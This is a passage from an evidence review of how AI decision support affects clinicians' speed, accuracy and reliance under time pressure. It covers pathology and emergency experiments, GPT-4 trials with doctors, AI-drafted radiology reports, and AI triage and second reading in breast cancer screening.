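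| Anything else, mostly answering for the first time | 49 | 14 |
| All decisions | 306 | 102 |

Wrong recommendations did little visible harm, since clinicians changed only two decisions to match them. But clinicians also corrected only 15 of the 66 decisions they had gotten wrong before seeing a right recommendation.

The recommendations probably didn't cause the whole improvement. They appeared only after the report ended, and until then the two AI displays showed the same kinds of information. Yet among answers given during the report and never changed, 64% were right in cases that later had recommendations, compared with 55% in cases that didn't. The recommendations can't have improved those answers. If a few people corrected wrong answers afterwards, that would raise the 64% figure slightly, because those answers would no longer count in this group, but chance may account for much of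 the gap. The overall difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

Showing recommendations earlier would give them more influence, but the software would have less information to base them on. Clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted this advice. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations and twelve said they had ignored them. One senior emergency physician found even wrong advice useful because it made them stop and think. A surgical trainee worried that they would be afraid to go against the software's advice in a real emergency.

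### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested a much tighter deadline on 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each session. The table shows how far their estimates were from the true figure, in percentage points.

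| | No countdown | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The average error fell by 1.8 points when participants used AI without a countdown, and by 3.1 points when they used it with one. This is consistent with AI helping more under time pressure, but the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance. Everyone used the AI in the second session, so practice may also have contributed to the reductions.

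The pathologists gave the AI's estimates more weight when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 (keeping their own earlier estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a pathologist went from right to wrong when the AI's estimate was wrong. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one type of DNA test needs. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 points compared with 19, but with so few cases this too could be chance.

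In another 29 judgements, pathologists changed from a wrong answer to a right one when they had a correct AI estimate. That is fewer than the 38 judgements that changed from right to wrong, although the AI reduced the average error. Some of these changes would probably have happened without AI, because a pathologist who estimates the same image twice may give one estimate above 25% and one below.

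### Does pressure always increase reliance?

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that time pressure increases reliance on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure reliance on AI, describes the evidence as robust, citing the alien experiment and the pathology study. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed, because some experiments have found that people rely less on automated advice when they are hurried.

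The order in which people see the advice may explain part of the conflict, because in two experiments hurried people stayed closer to whichever answer came first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw the AI's prediction at the start. With less time, they were less likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, people answered before seeing the advice. With less time, they were less likely to change their answer to match it.

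The alien experiment broadly fits this explanation. Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points when people saw the AI's advice first and by 8 points when they answered first. If the explanation is right, asking doctors to answer first in an emergency would protect them from wrong advice but also make them more likely to stick with their own mistakes.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them change their answer. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds, compared with 30 in the other conditions, and became less accurate. They seemed worse both at accepting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice, though neither change was clear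 in the statistical analysis. They had about ten seconds left on average, so the timer seems to have made them rush more than they needed to.

### Heavy caseloads

Outside experiments, time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a time limit on each one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans over twelve years, looking for blood clots in the lungs. Each radiologist's workload doubled, but the time per scan stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that AI improved the workflow without making decisions worse.

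Stable reading times are weak evidence that AI helped radiologists keep up without missing more clots. Other changes over the twelve years could have helped them keep up, and the time per scan doesn't show how many clots they missed. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it cleared and 84% of those it flagged. The 97% could include some cases where radiologists relied too much on the AI, but agreement on cleared scans should be high anyway because most of them show no clot.

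### Where AI helps most, and where its errors pass

The case for using AI under time pressure starts with the mistakes people make when they are rushed. In *The PERFORM Study*, resident doctors answered questions about cases in obstetrics and gynaecology. Their accuracy fell from 73% without a time limit to 50% with one, while language models' accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. The timed questions were somewhat harder, and adjusting for this raises the residents' timed score to about 57%. The study tested the doctors and the models separately, so it doesn't show whether using AI would have made the doctors more accurate.

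Help that takes time to use may be much less useful under a deadline. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answered clinical questions before and after using a search engine for medical literature. The share they got right rose by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10 under high pressure. An AI recommendation takes less time to read than a set of search results, but checking it properly may take just as long.

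One objection is that hurried people skip this check. How much that matters depends on how accurate the AI is compared with people who are equally rushed. In the alien experiment, someone who accepted every recommendation unread would have scored 70%, which is 19 points more than hurried people scored without AI, but only 4 points more than unhurried people did. Even careless use of the AI could therefore have raised average scores under time pressure, though the remaining errors might have been more serious.

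An emergency department could ask for a first answer only on cases where a serious AI error is most likely. If those were one case in five, the 14 extra seconds measured in the alien experiment would add less than three seconds to the average case. But those cases are hard to identify in advance, because the AI may be confident when it is wrong.

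## Do language-model advisers and draft reports save time?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions about a patient, summarise a long file such as an asylum claim, or draft a report. Using this help takes longer than reading a probability score. A doctor who consults a chatbot has to describe the case, read the reply and perhaps ask again. A radiologist who receives a draft report has to compare it with the image and correct it.

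Time on task has two parts, deciding and writing. Suppose a radiologist spends 100 seconds studying an X-ray and 90 seconds dictating the report. If a draft replaces the dictation with 20 seconds of reading and 30 of correcting, it saves 40 seconds without changing how carefully the radiologist looks. If the draft is so convincing that the radiologist also studies the image for only 60 seconds, the saving doubles to 80 seconds, but half of it comes from looking less. Researchers who record only the total time can't tell how much of a saving comes from faster writing and how much from less time studying the image.

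### Doctors with GPT-4

Two randomised trials tested GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, as an adviser to American doctors. In both, doctors had an hour to work through written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 could therefore save time by replacing some of the searching, which is not possible when a radiologist simply reads an image.

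In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six difficult cases to diagnose. For each case, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored all of these parts without knowing which doctors had access to GPT-4.

The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), came from much the same team and tested doctors' decisions about what to do next, such as whether to biopsy a lung nodule found by chance on a scan. The 92 doctors received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers.

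| | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | +2 points (−4 to +8) | +6.5 points (+2.7 to +10.2) |
| Time per case without GPT-4 | 565 s | 690 s |
| Time per case with GPT-4 | 519 s | 802 s |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | −82 s (−195 to +31) | +119 s (+17 to +221) |
| Score of GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |

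The scores and times are medians for diagnosis and means for management. The management scores look low because the graders' checklists included every reasonable answer, so 40% is not a failing mark.

In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 had no clear effect on speed or quality. The data are consistent with anything from a time saving of about a third to a slight slowdown. Doctors who already used language models more than once a month appeared to save more time, at 140 seconds per case, but chance could explain this too.

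GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the doctors who were using it. This may be because the researchers had refined their instructions to the model and pasted in the whole case, whereas the doctors had no training in how to prompt it. Doctors may also have stuck with their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test any of these explanations. The result also doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace a doctor, because other doctors had already examined the patients and summarised the relevant facts.

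In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 gave better answers but took about 17% longer per case, which would add more than three hours over 100 cases. They finished an average of 3.9 cases in the hour, compared with 4.3 for doctors without it.

Longer answers may explain some of the higher score. Graders gave credit for correct points and took nothing off for wrong ones, so a doctor who wrote more had more chances to score. In the preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), the researchers warned that wordiness alone might explain the gain. In the published version, they adjusted for answer length, which reduced the advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7 (interval 0.7 to 6.7).

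Each additional minute on a case was associated with a score 0.6 points higher, so the two extra minutes would account for only about 1.2 points of the improvement. However, the researchers suggest that using GPT-4 may have made doctors pause and reconsider the patient's circumstances. They propose a trial in which one group has to stop and think without AI. If that group improved as much, hospitals could get the benefit without the chatbot.

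GPT-4 improved the doctors' answers but did not clearly make them safer. In the paper, 4.2% of answers with GPT-4 carried a high likelihood of harm, compared with 2.9% without it, while 8.5% carried a medium likelihood, compared with 11.4% without it. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 made little or no difference to harm, although the hospital's press release, Mitchell's *Better Together* (2025), announced that doctors with chatbots had made safer decisions.

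The two trials' effects on time differ by about 200 seconds, more than chance would usually produce. Clinicians may have more to discuss with a chatbot when deciding what to do for a patient than when naming a disease. But the trials also differed in their cases, scoring and participants. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, cautions against taking the difference as proof that language models help more with one kind of reasoning than the other.

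Both trials ran between November 2023 and April 2024, and newer models have since surpassed GPT-4. A better model should give better advice, but it may not save much time if doctors still have to type in the case and read a long reply.

### An adviser that reads the notes

Clinicians can avoid the typing if the model reads what they have already written. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, uses AI Consult, a tool that checks electronic notes in the background during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of its clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging staff to use the tool.

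A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors. About half the officers had access to AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o according to Michigan Public (2026). That model dates from 2024, and newer models are better than it too.

The tool improved the quality of the officers' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without. If the two groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for that difference spans at least the range from 0.4 points lower with AI support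 to 0.8 points higher. Treatment failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a one-fifth reduction in them.

These results measure quality and don't show whether the visits became shorter. Reading the tool's comments takes time, and the clinician may then ask the patient more questions or order another test. Clinicians might recover some of that time later if fewer patients return with the same problem, but timing each visit would not capture that saving.

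### Draft reports in a working hospital

The evidence on time is better for draft radiology reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied drafts at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. The group's software took the X-ray, an earlier one for comparison and the reason for the examination, and usually wrote a full report within about three seconds. Radiologists could edit the draft in their normal reporting program.

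The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used one.

| | Before drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average documentation time | 189.2 s | 159.8 s |
| Reports later corrected with an addendum | 16 (0.13%) | 17 (0.14%) |

The time fell by 15.5% for radiologists who used draft reports. A comparison group who did not use drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up at the hospitals is unlikely to explain the result. Removing any single radiologist from the analysis did not change the result much.

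The estimated saving could still be too high, because radiologists could choose whether to open a draft. If they tended to open drafts for straightforward X-rays, those reports would have been quicker anyway. The total time saved is also uncertain. A saving of 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 X-rays comes to about 98 hours, which fits the researchers' estimate that the work would need 67 shifts instead of 79. But they also put the total at just over 63 hours, or about 19 seconds per X-ray.

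Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which half had been written with drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that accuracy was no worse with drafts. If about 5% of unassisted reports contained a serious error, a comparison of 400 reports with 400 could easily miss a rise to 7%. The corrections are even less informative, because there were so few that the true rate could have halved or doubled. The researchers worked for Northwestern and were testing software developed there.

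Other studies report time savings from almost nothing to over 40%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which draft reports cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 seconds to 19.8. Sensitivity rose for several findings. For a widened shadow in the centre of the chest, it rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the software's developer.

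*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* measured writing time and found a smaller effect. The average across three radiologists fell from 114 seconds to 105, a difference that could be due to chance. One radiologist went from 72 seconds to 52 and another from 143 to 127, but the third slowed from 134 to 147. Some people may find it quicker to write their own report than to correct a draft.

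The largest set of reports comes from a company. In Hall's *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (2026), Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, says drafts improved efficiency by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports. If efficiency means reports per hour, that is about 17% and 24% less time per report. Kottler also says AI improved "enhanced detection" by an average of 40% in the company's research, which is not the same as a 40% rise in sensitivity.

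### Fewer serious disagreements with First Read

In November 2026, the Israeli company Aidoc announced results for First Read, its experimental software for drafting reports. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing which involved First Read, and recorded disagreements likely to matter to the patient.

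| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: significant disagreements | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray: significant disagreements | 4.8% | 3.3% |

With First Read, there were about 20 fewer significant disagreements per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. If the effect is real, it matters more than saving a few seconds on each report. With so many cases, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the company's interest in the result is a reason for caution. The comparison is fair only if similar radiologists read similar cases with and without First Read, and blinding the reviewers doesn't ensure that. These figures measure quality, so they don't show whether radiologists saved time.

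### Does editing a draft invite overreliance?

A draft report could encourage overreliance more than a score does, because it looks finished. A radiologist who sees "82% probability of pneumonia" still has to decide what to write, but could sign a well-written draft as it is. Written explanations made people more likely to accept wrong predictions in several of the experiments described earlier. Omissions may be especially dangerous, because a fluent report that describes a chest as normal contains no sign that it has left out a fracture.

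Huang and colleagues reply that editing a draft is already normal practice, because senior radiologists routinely check and correct trainees' reports. Their reviewers also checked for omissions and found no significant difference between reports written with and without drafts.

The radiologists changed the drafts a good deal. The number of words they added, removed or replaced was typically equal to 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. This shows that they were not just signing what the software had written. But many of the edits may have been changes of style, and a radiologist who rewrites a whole report can still miss a finding that the draft left out.

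The drafts sometimes left out important findings. Huang and colleagues separately tested whether the software's reports could be used to flag collapsed lungs. Among 97,651 X-rays, radiologists identified 33 urgent and unexpected cases in their final reports, and the alert system missed nine. In eight of those nine, the radiologist had called the collapse small, suspected or uncertain, while the software had reported no significant collapse.

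Even this test could understate the software's errors, because it treated the radiologist's final report as correct. If a radiologist had accepted a draft that missed a collapsed lung, the study would have counted the software as right. This effect was probably limited because most of the 97,651 X-rays were likely reported without drafts, but it would be larger in a hospital where every radiologist used them.

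Some evidence suggests that drafts can raise the quality of less experienced radiologists' work. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray separately, one by editing an AI draft and the other from scratch. Senior radiologists then revised the reports. The juniors' average quality score was 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without, and the scores varied less with drafts, which suggests fewer poor reports. But as with AI predictions, the average can improve even if juniors follow the software's mistakes in some cases.

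Researchers could test this directly by putting known errors into some drafts and comparing how many remain after editing with how often the same radiologists make those errors when writing from scratch. Neither the Northwestern study nor the First Read study did this. It would also help to time the image reading and the writing separately. If drafts shortened only the writing time, there would be less reason to worry about the speed.

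Hospitals that already use AI drafts can search their own records for draft errors that radiologists accepted. Kottler describes using language models to compare radiologists' final reports with the AI's output, then having a radiologist review a sample of the cases where the two agree as well as those where they differ. Checking the agreements is essential because they include any mistakes the original radiologist copied from the draft.

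## Is more time saved by quicker decisions or by fewer human decisions?

The largest savings come from breast screening, where AI has cut the number of readings by almost half. Speeding up each reading tends to save less. The meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues found an average reduction in reading time of 27%, and the randomised trial of chest CT in Seoul found none. But readings are easiest to remove where two people read every image, and removing them may free only a small part of a radiologist's week.

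### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for further tests, one or more radiologists make the final decision, a step called arbitration or consensus. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports that a second reader raises the number of cancers found by 6% to 15% while keeping recalls low.

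Having a second radiologist read every mammogram is beneficial but takes a lot of work. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer, so nearly all second readings confirm that a normal mammogram is normal. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes three ways to add AI. It can replace the second reader, choose which mammograms need two readers, or show its marks to both radiologists, which doesn't reduce the number of readings.

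### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish trial MASAI used AI to choose how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

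*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final result, on interval cancers, two years after screening. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

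| | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening needed 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The small rise in recalls could be due to chance.

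Interval cancers were the trial's main test of safety, because they include cancers that the radiologists missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the top of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it narrowly was. An 18% increase, the top of that range, would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,000 women.

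Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain this. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening did not make interval cancers much more common, and weaker evidence that it made them rarer.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the additional cancers would probably have gone undetected until the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers raises sensitivity without helping patients. Cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, which are more likely to be harmless, rose from 45 to 68, though about half of the increase was in the most aggressive grade. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers treated.

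MASAI also combined fewer readings with AI marks. The marks may have helped the single reader find cancers that a second reader would have caught, so the result does not show that one reader would do as well without the marks.

### Readings and minutes

Cutting the number of readings by 44% does not necessarily cut reading time by 44%. The next table shows how changes in speed would affect the total reading time for 1,000 women, starting from one minute per reading. The 27% comes from the meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues, and the 9% is the slowdown in the Seoul trial, which could have been due to chance.

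| Arrangement | Hours of reading |
|---|---|
| Double reading | 34.6 |
| Double reading, each reading 27% shorter | 25.2 |
| MASAI's readings, no change in speed | 19.2 |
| MASAI's readings, each 9% longer | 21.0 |
| MASAI's readings, each 27% shorter | 14.0 |

Removing readings saves more time than the 27% speed-up, and doing both saves the most. Removing readings still saves more if the remaining readings become slightly slower. The remaining readings would have to take 79% longer to cancel the saving.

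The table probably overstates the saving in minutes, because the readings that AI removes are likely to be quick ones. Judging by the number of readings, at most about 15% of women in MASAI's AI group had a second reading, and their mammograms looked the most suspicious. If those mammograms took twice as long to read as the others, total reading time would fall by about 37%.

### Normal mammograms in Germany

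The German study PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, timed radiologists' readings of mammograms. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but each could choose whether to use AI software. The AI group included every woman for whom at least one radiologist had used it.

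The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal before anyone opened them. It also served as a form of second reader. If a radiologist was about to clear a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, a safety alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. The safety alert led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers in the AI group.

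The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the normal tag before choosing which software to use. Some read the tagged mammograms with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the others. The AI group therefore had more easy cases, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the control group. The researchers tested their correction in simulations, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

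The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those with a safety alert. The mean was 39 seconds for those tagged normal and 67 seconds for all the others, a difference the study reports as 43%.

That 43% difference does not measure time saved by AI, because the researchers could not record reading times in the control group. Radiologists would probably read the easy mammograms faster even without the software, as the Korean radiologists did with clear chest X-rays. If the German radiologists had always spent 39 seconds on the easy mammograms and 67 on the others, the study would have found the same 43% difference even if AI had saved no time.

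The safety alert may have added time, because radiologists had to look again after reaching a decision. But it was rare, since the software identified only 1.5% of mammograms in the AI group as highly suspicious. Even if the alert caused the whole 69-second gap in reading time between those mammograms and the unclassified ones, it would have added only about one second per mammogram on average.

### Leaving normal mammograms unread

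The PRAIM researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, there would have been 56.7% fewer readings, but reading time would have fallen by a smaller percentage because those readings were shorter.

| | Share of mammograms | Mean reading time | Share × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 56.7% | 39 s | 22.1 s |
| All others | 43.3% | 67 s | 29.0 s |
| Total | 100% | | 51.1 s |

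Not reading the mammograms tagged as normal would save 22.1 of every 51.1 seconds, or about 43% of reading time. The study's 43% is the difference in reading time between the two kinds of mammogram, and the match is a coincidence. If the software had tagged 80% of mammograms as normal and the reading times had stayed the same, that difference would still be 43%, but not reading the tagged ones would save 70% of reading time.

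The estimate assumes that both radiologists work at the speeds measured with the AI software. Radiologists who read only the harder mammograms might also slow down, or become more alert because a larger share of those mammograms would show cancer.

In this scenario, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's, and its recall rate 15% lower. Radiologists would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers they found in the AI group, because the software had tagged those 20 as normal. Two readings of every mammogram tagged normal, at 39 seconds each, would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly 170 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Across the whole AI group, radiologists needed about four hours of reading per cancer. They might prevent more harm by spending the time elsewhere, but a programme that stopped reading these mammograms would have to accept that no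 person would check them for cancer.

The researchers do not yet know how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed. Some of those will have appeared as interval cancers, which the study's follow-up was too short to count.

As long as one radiologist reads every mammogram, AI can remove at most half of the usual readings. Larger savings require leaving some mammograms to the software alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal that could remove about 70% of human readings while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. At Norway's detection rate, that is about one missed cancer for every 6,000 women screened.

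### Disagreements create more work

When AI replaces the second reader, it may disagree with the radiologist more often than a colleague would. In a simulation by Sharma and colleagues using 275,900 past mammograms from Britain and Hungary, the share needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. They estimated that the total workload would still fall by 30.0% to 44.8%, depending on how long arbitration takes. The table reproduces both figures for 100 women.

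| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings | 200 | 100 | −50% |
| Arbitrations | 3.3 | 12.3 | +273% |
| Workload if arbitration takes as long as one reading | 203.3 | 112.3 | −44.8% |
| Workload if it takes as long as four | 213.2 | 149.2 | −30.0% |

AI removes 100 readings but adds 9 arbitrations, so the saving disappears if each arbitration takes as much staff time as about 11 readings. That could happen where several radiologists meet to discuss each case. For Norway, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, allow one minute for an ordinary reading and five minutes for each of 2.5 radiologists in an arbitration. With those figures, an arbitration takes as much staff time as 12.5 readings, and AI would increase the workload by 5%.

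Hovda and colleagues assumed generous times to avoid underestimating the work. With the measured averages of 41 seconds for a reading and 2 minutes 12 seconds per radiologist for consensus, AI would reduce the workload by about 12%. Neither estimate is a forecast for Norway, because other software might disagree with radiologists less often.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated using Google's software as the second reader of mammograms from 115,973 British women. Ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3%. They counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, which reduced the overall saving to 32.1%. The simulated cancer detection rate rose by at least 17.7%.

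The saving also depends on how many people take part in each arbitration. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) studied 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. In their main scenario, AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that a woman did not need a recall. Radiologists also rechecked mammograms that AI flagged but the usual double reading had cleared. Together, these changes would cut the number of human readings by 31% with one arbiter, 25% with two and 19% with three.

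Radiologists did the extra reviews during actual patient care, but the reduction in readings was simulated. They reviewed 1,345 flagged mammograms, about 90% of them in a minute or less, and found 11 more cancers. Without these reviews, the saving with one arbiter would have been 37% instead of 31%. Finding one more cancer per 1,000 women probably justifies the smaller saving.

Arbitration can also discard correct AI findings. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from 50,000 women. Sensitivity and specificity were non-inferior when AI replaced the second reader. The arbiters corrected many of the software's false alarms but also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

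### A small part of the week

Even a large cut in the time spent reading screening mammograms may free little of a radiologist's working time. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway, which had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions in 2024. At one minute per reading, it takes 6.5 full-time radiologists to read 247,122 mammograms twice, which is 9% of the centres' radiologist time. Radiologists spend the rest of their time on work such as examining women with symptoms and following up suspicious mammograms.

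Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore free about 4.5% of working time, or roughly an hour and a half in a 35-hour week. Making every reading 27% faster would free about 2.5%, or less than an hour. Removing readings still saves more, but neither change would do much to relieve a shortage of radiologists. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers.

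A rise in recalls could cancel the time saved. Replacing one reader saves a minute per woman, while assessing a woman after a recall takes a radiologist about an hour. One additional recall for every 60 women would use up all the time saved, before counting any extra consensus meetings. In Norway, that would raise the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. The increase in MASAI was much smaller, about one additional recall for every 660 women, and in PRAIM the rate fell slightly. The risk would be greater with software that raises many more false alarms or with arbiters who accept more of them.

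### More scans per radiologist

In most hospital work, one radiologist reads each scan, so there is no second reading to remove. AI can reduce the number of human decisions only by handling some cases alone, as in the calculation by Agarwal and colleagues, where most cases went to either the AI or an unaided radiologist. Otherwise, a hospital can save radiologists' time only by helping each of them work faster.

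At first sight, this happened in the rollout of blood-clot software that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied. They used 117,063 scans from eight sites in an American hospital system between 2012 and 2024. A radiologist still signed every report.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 54,150 | 62,915 |
| Radiologists | 309 | 187 |
| Average scans per radiologist per month | 5.3 | 10.4 |
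| Average time from order to diagnosis | 3.57 hours | 3.72 hours |
| Scans from emergency departments | 56% | 75% |

Each radiologist read about twice as many of these scans per month, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed close to 3.6 hours and patients' death rates were roughly unchanged.

These figures do not show that AI made radiologists more productive. The number of scans rose by only 16%, and much of the increase per person came from a 39% fall in the number of radiologists reading them. AI might have made that fall possible, but the hospitals might also have reorganised their staff for other reasons. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the workforce and long-term trends could explain the increase. Ten scans a month is only about one every two working days, so these scans were probably a small part of each radiologist's job, and they may have read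 fewer scans of other kinds.

The time from order to diagnosis is a poor measure of reading speed. It includes waiting for the scan and for a radiologist to open it, so it could hide a change of several minutes in reading time. The share of emergency scans also grew. Hospitals usually hurry these scans, so the increase could have shortened the average and hidden a slowdown elsewhere.

The software was supposed to move scans with suspected clots to the top of the list. For the typical radiologist, more than 99% of its alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so it had little chance to shorten the wait. For scans that showed a clot, the time from order to diagnosis rose from 3.23 hours to 3.61.

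Stable death rates are only weak evidence that accuracy held. About 5% of patients died within 30 days of their scan, many probably from other causes. According to the paper, these clots kill over 30% of untreated patients and under 10% of treated ones. If AI led radiologists to miss a clot in one more scan out of every 200, a gap of 20 percentage points between those rates would raise overall deaths by about 0.1 points. With roughly 42,000 patients in each period, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.3 points.

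Radiologists rejected 30% of AI flags in the first year and 12% by the second, a drop that could reflect learning or overreliance. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that fear of blame for a missed clot may have encouraged them to agree with the AI. Researchers would need an independent diagnosis for the flagged scans to tell these explanations apart.

The hospitals introduced the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, so comparing them could provide stronger evidence about AI's effect. The researchers plan to do this in later work. But the three largest sites, which account for 75% of the scans, all started in August or September 2019. Most of the scans could therefore be compared only with scans from five smaller hospitals that had not yet introduced AI, and part of the comparison period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

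## What is known outside medicine?

Few studies outside medicine both time professionals and check their decisions. The earlier experiments with factory inspectors and tutors were able to do both because the researchers already knew which circuit boards were faulty and which messages of praise were effective. Researchers who study judges, caseworkers or loan officers at work rarely know the correct decisions in advance. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes field experiments on automated decision systems as "still a nascent effort".

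### Outcomes that stay hidden

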